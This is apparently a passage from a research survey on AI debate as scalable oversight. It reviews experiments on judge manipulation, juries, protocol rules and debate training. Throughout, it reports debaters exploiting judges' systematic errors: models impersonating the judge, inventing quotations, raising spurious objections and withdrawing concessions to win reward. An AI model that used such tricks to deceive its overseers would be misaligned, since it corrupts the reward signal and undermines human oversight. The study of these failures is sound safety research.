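| Anchoring | Moved the places where earlier information reappeared | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
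| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as false dilemmas | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used technical-sounding terms that added no substance | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Wrote at greater length and gave one more reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Moving a manipulation from one side to the other changed a side's share of verdicts by about 17 percentage points. The effect was statistically significant only when the manipulations were pooled. Liu and colleagues had planned for 80 judges per manipulation, too few to reliably detect an effect of this size. They found no evidence that any manipulation worked better than another.

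Several features of the design affect how far the result applies to AI debate:

- Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if at least one of six model judges changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed the other way. The result is therefore an estimate for manipulations that already worked on a model. Training would also select for whatever works, so this is less artificial than it may seem.
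- They left the other side's text unchanged, so no opponent ever objected to a fallacy or asked what a technical term meant. A live opponent might have cancelled some of the effect.
- The verbose side gave an extra reason, and a judge may have been right to give it some weight. By the definition above, part of the largest shift may not be rhetorical.
- The models followed instructions to manipulate. The study did not test whether debaters would learn to do so in training.

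Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side with the right answer spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the order was fixed within each story, so the two stories in which the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first may have been easier to judge.

After giving their verdicts, judges said which side they thought was biased. The 88 who correctly identified the manipulated side had voted for it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent among the others. Noticing the manipulation may have made them less likely to vote for that side, but people may also be quicker to see bias in a side they have just voted against.

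### Judge hacking

Training rewards a debater for winning, so it can discover what sways a judge without being instructed to. Judge hacking occurs when a debater learns to win by exploiting the judge's systematic errors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that Voudouris, Witte and Akata showed in 2026 that such errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that they called urgently for solutions.

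Training against a fallible judge can produce the same problem without an opponent. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that models do not reliably judge whether an answer they are shown is correct. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems and rewarded answers that another model accepted as correct. With one judge, the share of a model's answers to new problems that the judge accepted rose from 69 to 90 per cent, while the share that were correct fell from 61 to 59 per cent. With a weaker judge, acceptance rose to 99 per cent and accuracy fell to 43 per cent. Rewarding the same model for correct answers instead raised its accuracy by about five points, so the model was capable of improving.

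One accepted solution worked through every step correctly and then gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41. An opponent could have pointed out the mistake, which is a good reason to expect debate to reduce judge hacking. Debaters would still have an incentive to hack the judge, because they would gain from any error that remained after the opponent's reply. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained on a single turn learned to add remarks such as "The judge is convinced".

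The danger depends on whether the judge's errors are random or systematic. If a judge answers a question wrongly 10 per cent of the time by chance, the majority of three independent answers is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. Repetition does not help if the judge misunderstands the question in the same way each time. A judge can also make one kind of error more often than another. In 14 of the 20 conditions examined in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, at least 70 per cent of the judge's errors were accepting a wrong answer rather than rejecting a right one.

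Protocols that split a claim into sub-claims let debaters influence which questions reach the judge. Suppose a judge is consistently wrong about 1 per cent of questions, scattered at random, and a dishonest debater can choose among 300 ways of arguing, each ending in a different question. The chance that the judge gets at least one of those questions wrong is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. A debater that has learned which questions the judge gets wrong can choose an argument that ends in one of them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from AISI, therefore distinguishes the questions people normally face from those that trained debaters would bring to them. A judge who makes few errors on the first kind may still make many on the second.

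### Letting a debater overrule the judge

The AISI post proposes a rule for cases where the judge makes few errors but nobody knows where they are. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it, as in the sensitivity protocol:

1. Before the debate, Bob fixes a test that marks some possible questions as ones the judge would get wrong.
2. The test may mark at most a fraction ε of questions.
3. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

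If the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of errors. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a claim needs a majority of 99 papers, and that Bob may overrule the judge on up to 10 per cent of them, or nine papers. If 66 papers support the claim, Alice keeps at least 57 and wins. If only 55 do, Bob can reduce her total to 46 and she loses, even though her claim is true.

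Bob's test would be far too large to write out, so the protocol uses a method from cross-examination. It saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Whenever a question comes up, a fresh copy of Cliff decides whether to reject the judge's answer. The overseer also puts a random sample of questions to Cliff to check that he does not reject too many answers. Cliff would have to know a lot about the judge's errors in advance, which could be very hard, as the post acknowledges.

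The main difficulty is choosing the set of questions used to measure ε. If the set covers everything people might ask, the questions relevant to one debate are such a tiny fraction of it that Bob could overrule the judge on all of them. A commenter on the post raised a similar objection, using the problem of whether a given computer program ever stops. Measuring ε is also hard when nobody knows the right answers. The replies suggest comparing the judge's answers with those of experts who have much more time, or raising ε until the system can no longer do useful work and then lowering it a little. The second method shows how much protection is possible while keeping the system useful, but not how much the overseer needs. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists protection against systematic human error among its open problems.

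### Juries

Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggested that a diverse jury might reduce judge hacking. The idea has support from jury theorems, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, give conditions under which groups decide better than individuals. In the simplest case, each juror is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. A majority of three is then right with probability

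3p² − 2p³,

which is greater than p if p is above one half and smaller if p is below it.

Rhetoric can push jurors' accuracy below 50 per cent. If each juror is right 55 per cent of the time, and manipulation by the dishonest side lowers this by the 8.6 points that Liu and colleagues measured, each juror will be right only 46.4 per cent of the time.

| Jurors | Majority right, no manipulation | Majority right, all jurors affected |
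|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 46.4% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 44.6% |
| 7 | 60.8% | 42.2% |

A larger jury increases the manipulation's effect, from 8.6 to 18.6 points with seven jurors. But if the manipulation affects only one juror in three, the majority is still right 53 per cent of the time. A jury therefore helps if its members have different weaknesses, so that no single trick works on most of them. A debater trained against the whole jury would still search for a trick that does, so Voudouris, Witte and Akata ask how a jury performs on the worst claims a debater could bring, as well as on average.

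Copies of one model are likely to share weaknesses, and Carro and colleagues found that majority voting preserved the error when most members of a single-model panel held the same false belief. Disagreement among jurors doesn't necessarily make their verdicts more reliable. The AI jury in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) was unanimous in only 38.3 per cent of its decisions, but the researchers had no known right answers, so they could not tell whether the majority was usually correct.

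### Which errors can dialogue rules block?

In 38 per cent of the wrong debate verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest debater. In 29 per cent, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition, and in 25 per cent, the judge had stopped after one round. A protocol can address the first and last of these causes directly by keeping a list of unanswered challenges for the judge to see and requiring another round before a verdict.

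| Source of error | Rule that could help | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| The judge overlooks a dropped point | Show unanswered challenges, or count them as conceded | Debaters can raise more points than the other side has room to answer |
| A word changes its meaning | Let the opponent obtain a definition through cross-examination | The judge has to see why the definition matters |
| A longer case looks stronger | Give both sides the same word limit | Debaters can still fill the space with weak reasons |
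| The argument contains a fallacy | Let the opponent challenge the faulty step | The judge has to recognise a bad answer |
| The judge favours the first or last speaker | Use simultaneous turns, or vary the order between judges | Each judge may still be biased |
| Early information anchors the judge | None within the dialogue | The bias affects how the judge weighs legal moves |
| Jargon sounds authoritative | Let the opponent ask for a plain definition | The judge may still credit the speaker with expertise |

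The debate instructions in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* count every dropped argument as conceded. Under this rule, a debater could no longer win by refuting one decisive point, which Irving and colleagues meant to allow. A narrower rule could count a dropped point as conceded only if the case of the debater who made it still depends on it.

Anchoring and jargon are harder for a dialogue system to control because its rules apply to propositions and types of move. If Paul says that his car has an airbag and then repeats the claim in technical language, his commitment store and the argument graph don't change, so no rule about legal replies can treat the two versions differently. The same instructions tell debaters that the judge will ignore style and rhetoric, but a protocol can't enforce that promise.

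If a formula decided from the graph, confident or technical language could still influence whoever turned the debaters' text into that graph. A separate model could rewrite both sides' arguments in the same plain style before the judge reads them. This would remove some jargon, but it might also remove a useful explanation or change what a debater meant.

The judge may also reach the wrong verdict after a debater has correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 wrong verdicts on logic problems by its strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Eleven came from the judge's own logical mistakes, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly. More rounds of objection would help such a judge only if they narrowed the dispute to a step it could follow. Wrong verdicts can also result from mistakes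 by the honest debater, who argues for the right answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), most of the human judges' mistakes stemmed from this debater's poor performance, mainly in choosing quotations.

Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that asks about the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide. In their study, judges who cited physical evidence for their verdicts were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others. That doesn't show that a checklist would help, because more careful judges may look for physical evidence without one. If a checklist also taught judges to trust physical evidence, a dishonest debater would learn to present its case in those terms.

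## What debate experiments show about the rules

Researchers have usually run debate experiments to test whether debate helps a judge, rather than to compare sets of rules. But every experimenter has to decide who speaks when, how much debaters may write and whether they may concede. These decisions vary enough between experiments to provide some evidence about the rules.

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of difficult reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested one-turn and two-turn debates between people, and Michael and colleagues tested longer ones. Three later studies used language models as debaters: *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* by Khan and colleagues, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates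 With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) by Arnesen, Rein and Michael.

Five experiments from 2026 gave the judge the same materials as the debaters. Carro and colleagues compared people and models as judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, used debate to label answers as right or wrong. Wells, Velja and colleagues trained models through debate, as did Kenton, Janzer and colleagues in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, by the research group Arcadia Alignment, imitated training by generating many answers and objections and favouring those that did best with the judge.

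| Experiment | Debaters and turns | Evidence and quotation checks | Conceding or changing sides | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | People; one or two turns | Judge lacks full access to the text | Assigned sides | People | No gain |
| Michael and colleagues | People; rounds continue until the judge stops | Judge sees only certified quotations | Assigned sides | People | Debate beat consultancy |
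| Khan and colleagues | Models; both write at once | Judge sees only certified quotations | Assigned sides | People and models | Debate beat consultancy |
| Kenton, Siegel and colleagues | Models; the second speaker sees the first's turn | Hidden text in some tasks, none in others | Assigned sides; in one variant a debater chooses | Weaker models | Mixed without hidden text |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Models trained against copies of themselves | Judge sees only quotations | Assigned sides | Model | Training raised judge accuracy |
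| Carro and colleagues | Models; three simultaneous rounds of up to 100 words | No hidden text or quotation check | Assigned sides; no conceding | People and models | People gained; models mixed |
| Elasky and colleagues | Models; a solution, then two simultaneous rounds | No hidden text | Critic may agree at the start but not switch later | Weaker models | Gain in three of five pairings |
| Kenton, Janzer and colleagues | Models; a solution, a critique of up to 150 words, sometimes a rebuttal | No hidden text or quotation check | Critic may agree, at a cost in reward | Weaker model | Less reward hacking |
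| Arcadia Alignment | Models; a solution, with or without a critique and rebuttal | No hidden text | Critic earns more by defeating the solution | Weaker models | Critiques usually helped; rebuttals mixed |
| Wells and colleagues | Models; a solution, a critique, sometimes two more turns | No hidden text | Critic can agree first and attack later | Models | Better solutions, but judge hacking |

### From hidden stories to visible problems

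Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not make judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues had more success when they let the judge decide how long to continue. As the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains, the judge in such experiments cannot read the 5,000- to 8,000-word story, but the debaters can give the judge some reliable evidence by showing certified quotations from it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), debate stopped helping when GPT-4 replaced Michael and colleagues' human debaters.

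Khan and colleagues got better results with models, especially when they optimised the debaters for persuasiveness. They also recorded how confident their human judges were, and found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy at every confidence threshold for counting a verdict. Arnesen and colleagues trained the debaters by self-play, in which a model argues against copies of itself, and this made the judge more accurate. A 2023 attempt to train debaters had produced no significant gain.

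In all these experiments, an opponent brings new evidence as well as new arguments. A consultant defending a false answer has no reason to quote the passage that refutes it, but an opposing debater does. The judge may then get the answer right without following much of the debate. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of the advantage comes from finding evidence.

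Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full, where it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. They also questioned the usual baseline, ordinary consultancy, which is so misleading that debate may look good merely by comparison. So they added open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Elasky and colleagues later made open consultancy their main baseline.

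### People judging unfamiliar facts

Carro and colleagues studied judges who may already hold a mistaken view. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One pair concerns US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The true statement is that the policy restricted an existing market, and the false one is that it supported exploratory research. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to choose the false statement.

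Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements. The 507 human judges chose one and rated their confidence before and after the debate or consultancy. About half started with the right general belief about the topic.

| What the judges did | Right before (%) | Right after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Read a debate, then answered a question on a related subtopic | 50.6 | 58.4 |
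| Read a debate before discussing it with other people | 52.0 | 63.0 |
| Read a debate before discussing it with two models | 50.5 | 54.3 |
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3 | 48.8 |

Only the first increase was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028), and the true benefit is probably smaller. The percentages imply that the group had 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. The other groups all started at about 50 per cent, so some of the 16-point rise may be due to this group's unusually low starting point.

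Three of the groups judged the same pair of statements before and after reading a debate. Their percentages imply that 157 of 324 judges were right before and 190 after, a rise from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent. Ten points therefore seems a better estimate of the gain. Accuracy after a debate was also about ten points higher than after consultancy, but the consultancy group was so small that chance could explain the difference.

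Judges who were more confident after the debate were more often right. Counting only verdicts given with at least 85 per cent confidence raised accuracy from 61.3 to 75.0 per cent. An overseer could use this threshold as a standard of proof, but it would leave 72 per cent of debates undecided, and a quarter of the accepted verdicts would still be wrong.

Experimenters usually make each side right half the time, but in practice a model may be right much more often. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told human evaluators that the model was correct most of the time but not always. In two studies, they found no overall advantage for the simple oversight protocols they tested, although in the first, arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong.

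The effect on overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right. Suppose seeing both sides raises the evaluator's accuracy by 10 points when the model is wrong and lowers it by 2 when the model is right. If the model is right half the time, overall accuracy rises by 4 points. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, overall accuracy falls by 0.8 points. An overseer who cares most about catching rare errors might still prefer to use debate in the second case.

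### Models as judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several language models, first without assigning them any beliefs.

| Judge | Right before debate (%) | Right after debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

The increase for GPT-5.2 and the decrease for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these judges already knew the right answer, so a debate could do little to help them but could confuse them. Gemma, a very small model, ended up slightly less accurate than a coin flip.

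The researchers instructed judge models to hold either a true or a false general belief, so that some judges started out mistaken. For Claude Sonnet 4, debate strengthened whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent with a true belief and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent with a false one. Consultancy weakened the belief, lowering accuracy from 92 to 75 per cent when it was true and raising it from 11 to 21 per cent when it was false. This may be because a debate always includes a case for what the judge already believes, while a consultant argues against that belief half the time.

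Other models behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy when assigned a false belief rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent after debate. Carro and colleagues told the judges both to answer from their assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept the false belief may have given more weight to the first instruction, so these results are weak evidence about how models revise their beliefs.

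### Panels and juries

Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of several judges. Majority votes by human judges rose from 43.1 per cent correct before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. These were the largest gains in the study, but they came from judges already counted in the individual results.

The simplest jury theorem predicts most of the extra gain. The judges who cast these votes were individually right about 47.5 per cent of the time before the debate and 60.7 per cent after. If three judges with those accuracies voted independently, the majority would be right 46.2 per cent of the time before the debate and 65.8 per cent after. Voting would therefore turn a 13-point individual gain into a gain of 19.6 points.

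Discussing the debate afterwards did not significantly improve people's accuracy further. In groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator, accuracy was 63.0 per cent after the debate and 62.2 per cent after the discussion. When people instead discussed the debate with two models that argued opposite sides, accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, not a significant change.

Each panel had three or seven model judges, and the researchers assigned their starting beliefs so that the majority was right in half the panels and wrong in the other half. If no judge changed its mind, majority voting would score about 50 per cent regardless of panel size. It scored 53.8 per cent with three judges and 56.3 per cent with seven. The design is a poor test of whether adding judges helps, because it gives larger panels the same even split between right and wrong majorities.

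The panels give better evidence about discussion. When the researchers required three copies of one model to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Judges in the minority changed their answers 53.8 per cent of the time, compared with 5.1 per cent for judges in the majority. The table shows how minority judges behaved when the panel did not have to agree.

| Panel | Right minority gave up its answer (%) | Wrong minority adopted the right answer (%) |
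|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8 | 17.7 |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5 | 8.6 |
| Three judges drawn from different models | 18.7 | 25.8 |
| Seven judges drawn from different models | 11.1 | 27.8 |

In the mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. The panellists also had different demographic personas, so the experiment does not show whether the mix of models or the personas caused the gain. For panels built from one model, the results support collecting separate votes. Mixed panels might be even more accurate with separate votes, but Carro and colleagues did not test that.

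### A critic whose advice the judge can use

Elasky and colleagues asked whether debate could provide more accurate labels for training. One model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second model, the critic, accepts or rejects the solution, and both then argue for their positions. A weaker judge labels the solution right or wrong. Unlike a debater with an assigned side, the critic never has to argue against a solution it has accepted.

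The problems came from programming contests and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. The researchers measured the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving nearly everything. The table shows debate's gain over open consultancy and how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves.

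| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Checked under consultancy (%) | Checked under debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

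Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic had almost no advantage, and the judge often summarised what it had read instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs both a critic with this advantage and a judge that verifies the critic's claims. Because the two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, they cannot tell whether either would be enough alone. The result also depends on the judge's instructions, since a simpler prompt halved the gain for the larger Qwen pair to 7.3 points.

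The benefit came mainly from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, it accepted them 7 to 10 points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This is useful for training, because rewarding wrong solutions teaches the model to produce more of them.

In those three pairings, the judge's macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's own, so the overseer could have used the critic's opinion directly with little loss. A judge becomes more important when training rewards the critic for misleading arguments, but these critics were not being trained to win.

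### Training with debate

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested what happens when critics do have that reason. RLAIF, in their paper's title, stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge's verdicts provide the reward. A model is reward hacking when it learns to earn this reward without doing the task better.

Researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The same model played Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticised it. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If it accepted the solution in a fraction r of those votes, Alice received r and Bob received 1 − r. In the baseline, the judge saw Alice's solution without a critique. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in a third condition that rewarded correct answers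 directly.

| Training reward | Highest accuracy on new problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6 |
| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7 |
| Known correct answers | 77.3 |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and training on known answers. The two-point difference is small, but accuracy then stayed near its peak under debate and declined under the baseline. A developer without correct answers would not know when to stop the baseline training before accuracy declined.

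To measure whether the judge was still useful, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient. If the judge accepts a right and c wrong answers, and rejects b wrong and d right ones, the coefficient is

(ab − cd) / √((a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d)).

The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 74 of these and 24 of the 25 wrong ones. It is correct 75 times out of 100, but its coefficient is only 0.08. The coefficient fell steadily during training in the baseline and remained stable for much longer under debate. Without an opponent, Alice learned to write comments impersonating the judge or Bob, and was doing so in almost every solution by about 60 per cent of the way through training.

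Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of Bob's critiques. In early trials without a limit, his critiques grew longer and longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer text. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrain the debaters. They also acknowledge that a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

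Another rule about form lowered accuracy. In a version without a critic, the researchers had Alice write her solution as short numbered steps, hoping to make it easier to check. Her accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster.

### Concessions disappear when they cost reward

Bob was originally instructed to be an honest broker who confirms correct solutions. Early in training he often confirmed them, but by the end he rarely conceded anything. In another version, he was instructed to give the strongest evidence against Alice and not to suggest that her solution was correct, even if he found no error. After training, Bob behaved the same way under both sets of instructions.

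The reward explains why, since Bob receives nothing if he confirms a correct solution and all eight votes accept it, but 0.125 if he invents an objection that wins one vote. Allowing concessions therefore won't produce them if conceding always reduces the speaker's reward. The rules of Barnes and colleagues partly avoided this problem by letting a debater concede an objection and still win.

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment. As Kenton, Janzer and colleagues describe it, the solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. When it had two turns, it learned to call the solution correct in the first and incorrect in the second. Prakken's rule against taking back a surrender would make the second move illegal. But a critic trained under that rule might attack from the start, so the rule would stop this trick without making the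 critic honest.

In experiments by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Bob also invented quotations from Alice's solution when the judge was weakened, and the judge accepted false quotations even though it could see the solution. A program can easily check whether a quoted sentence appears in the text. Experiments that hid the story from the judge relied on certified quotations, but checking quotations can also help when the judge can see the text.

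Incentives can also override an instruction to mislead. When the researchers told Alice to give a wrong answer, she at first complied, occasionally revealing the instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." Later in training she ignored the instruction and solved the problems correctly. This is a mild test, however, and a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to correct.

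In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou trained language-model agents under the prover-estimator protocol. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### Does the critic have to learn too?

Arcadia Alignment used a cheaper method to study the effect of optimising each debater separately. For each problem, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, for about $500. The judge estimated the probability that the proposer should win each exchange. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the proposer or the critic selected the most successful of several attempts.

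If N solutions are ranked from worst to best and the proposer draws n of them at random, with replacement, the probability that it ends up using the one at rank k is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the proposer uses the top-ranked solution 18 per cent of the time and the one ranked 25th only 0.03 per cent of the time. The same formula, with the ranking reversed, describes a critic that looks for the most damaging critique.

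On programming problems, selecting the solutions that a weak judge rated highest lowered the accuracy of the solutions. Adding a critique reversed this effect. Selecting the best critiques made no clear further difference, so an untrained critic seemed to be enough. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues concluded the opposite, because in their preliminary runs training against a fixed critic did no better than the baseline.

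The methods differ enough to explain the disagreement. Arcadia Alignment's main analysis used 28 problems, too few to detect a small effect. Selecting from a pool of answers also can't reveal a trick that a model learns on one problem and applies to others, as Alice did when she impersonated the judge. An untrained critic may work at first but become inadequate as the proposer learns to get past it.

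### When a rebuttal helps

Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added almost nothing. In the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict with and without them in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. They again found no benefit from rebuttals in a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which added mathematics problems.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also found that a rebuttal gave no advantage with their normal judge. They then weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning in private and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. With the weaker judge, a critique alone protected less against reward hacking, and adding Alice's rebuttal restored much of that protection. Arcadia Alignment's main judge gave its verdict in a single token, with no written reasoning. Rebuttals improved accuracy on programming problems and ARC puzzles but reduced it on formal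 proofs.

These results suggest that longer debates are most useful when the judge cannot work through the problem alone. But who speaks last could also explain the results. In the experiments where rebuttals helped, they also gave the proposer the last word, which had previously belonged to the critic. Elasky and colleagues used simultaneous turns, so nobody spoke last, and rebuttals made no difference. An experiment could test the two explanations by having a weak judge evaluate debates with simultaneous turns and debates with sequential turns, keeping the number of turns the same.

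Arcadia Alignment did test whether the benefit came from the extra text, by letting the proposer think for as many tokens as the full debate would have used. Debate still did better on programming problems and ARC puzzles, but extra thinking did better on formal proofs.

### Rules, evidence and ability

Few of these comparisons isolate the effect of a rule.

| Comparison | What else changes |
|---|---|
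| Debate against consultancy on a hidden story | The judge sees quotations chosen by both sides |
| A solution with and without a critique | The judge gets a second opinion from a stronger model |
| A critique with and without a rebuttal | The last word passes to the proposer |
| People against models as judges | The models already know most of the answers |

Elasky and colleagues controlled for the second opinion by adding another consultant on the programming problems. Debate still did better, which suggests that the critic's freedom to disagree helped beyond the extra computing power. However, the critic still had to be better than the judge at recognising errors. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate sometimes reduced accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, which suggests that the difference in ability can also be too large.

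None of the ten experiments in the first table keeps a formal commitment store. Carro and colleagues came close by requiring each debater to argue consistently from one general claim, such as that supersonic aircraft had existed. They feared that debaters trained to be truthful would otherwise say the same thing in different words. They also forbade concessions, so the debater with the false statement had to defend it for all three rounds. The experiment included no version that relaxed either rule, so it can't show how much the rules mattered. In Elasky and colleagues' setup, the critic commits to agreeing or disagreeing, but the rules don't track its individual claims.

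Other work has varied such rules more directly. Irving and colleagues compared debates with and without precommitment in their digit experiment, and Jiang and colleagues compared fixed sides with a protocol that let experts change their answers. Researchers have not yet run a controlled test of cross-examination with language models.

Researchers have also paid little attention to the rules on when a judge may decide. Michael and colleagues let judges stop early, which sometimes led to wrong verdicts. Liu and colleagues required judges to wait a minimum time on each turn and mark it as read before voting, but did not compare this with letting judges stop when they liked.

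None of the studies varied the burden of persuasion while holding the debates constant. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary runs, but this did no better than training without a critic. Allowing draws also leaves open which side should lose an unsettled case. In practice, the judge's tendencies may decide this. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the Qwen and Gemini judges tended to accept too many solutions when they saw no arguments, while Opus 4.5 rejected too many. A proposer with an uncertain solution would therefore do better before some judges than others under the same written rules.

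## Building a protocol and running it on free text

The debate experiments kept no formal commitment stores, probably because they are hard to keep. Formal rules apply to moves of a fixed type and to exact propositions, while models write prose. In a single sentence, a model can concede one point, attack another and change the meaning of a word. Somebody has to translate the prose into such moves and propositions before any rule can apply, and mistakes in the translation can affect who wins.

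### Sorting sentences into moves

Robinson and colleagues used language models for the translation. Their platform works through these steps:

1. It sorts each sentence into one of six moves, using the two previous turns as context.
2. It compares a new claim with the speaker's commitment store and discards the claim if it is already there.
3. It updates the store, with separate model calls to check whether a sentence concedes or retracts anything.
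4. It looks up the legal replies in a table.
5. It checks whether a concession or retraction has ended the debate.

The table lookup is mechanical, so most of the risk is in misclassifying the sentences. On a test set of 60 sentences, the three models scored a macro-F1 of 0.60 to 0.62 at classifying sentences by move. They often confused *why* with *question*, and GPT-4o's score rose to about 0.77 when the researchers left out the *why* sentences. The instructions may partly explain this, because one rule assigns every request for justification to *why* and another assigns every question without the word "why" to *question*. "How do you know?" fits both rules.

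*Understanding Clinical Cognitive Dialogues Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Models usually recognised the broad purpose of an utterance but often chose the wrong specific label, such as the wrong type of question.

In *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model labels each utterance using eight types of operation, such as observing, undermining and revising. A program then records what each claim depends on and whether it still stands. In a scripted 13-turn discussion between engineers, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 63 per cent of turns exactly right. Its score was only 30 per cent on the four turns that changed the standing of a claim or what the engineers were aware of, which are the turns that matter most to a commitment store.

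The same system did far better when the text announced each change plainly. On a set of logic problems whose premises change step by step, GPT-4o recorded the removal of a relevant premise in 4,355 of 4,361 cases. Making debaters state their moves openly therefore seems better than inferring the moves afterwards.

### Deciding whether two sentences mean the same

Robinson and colleagues' platform checks whether a claim is new by asking a model whether the claim is "already in or semantically similar to" the speaker's commitments. Similarity is too loose a test, because changing one important word in a claim makes it a new claim, and the platform might still discard it as a repetition.

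Under a stricter test, two sentences state the same proposition only if each entails the other. *BALAR* (2026) has a model check entailment in both directions, but it also accepts pairs where only one direction holds, as long as the other is not a contradiction. This is reasonable for grading answers that may leave out minor details. In a debate, the same rule would treat "the car is safe" and "the car is safe on dry roads" as the same claim.

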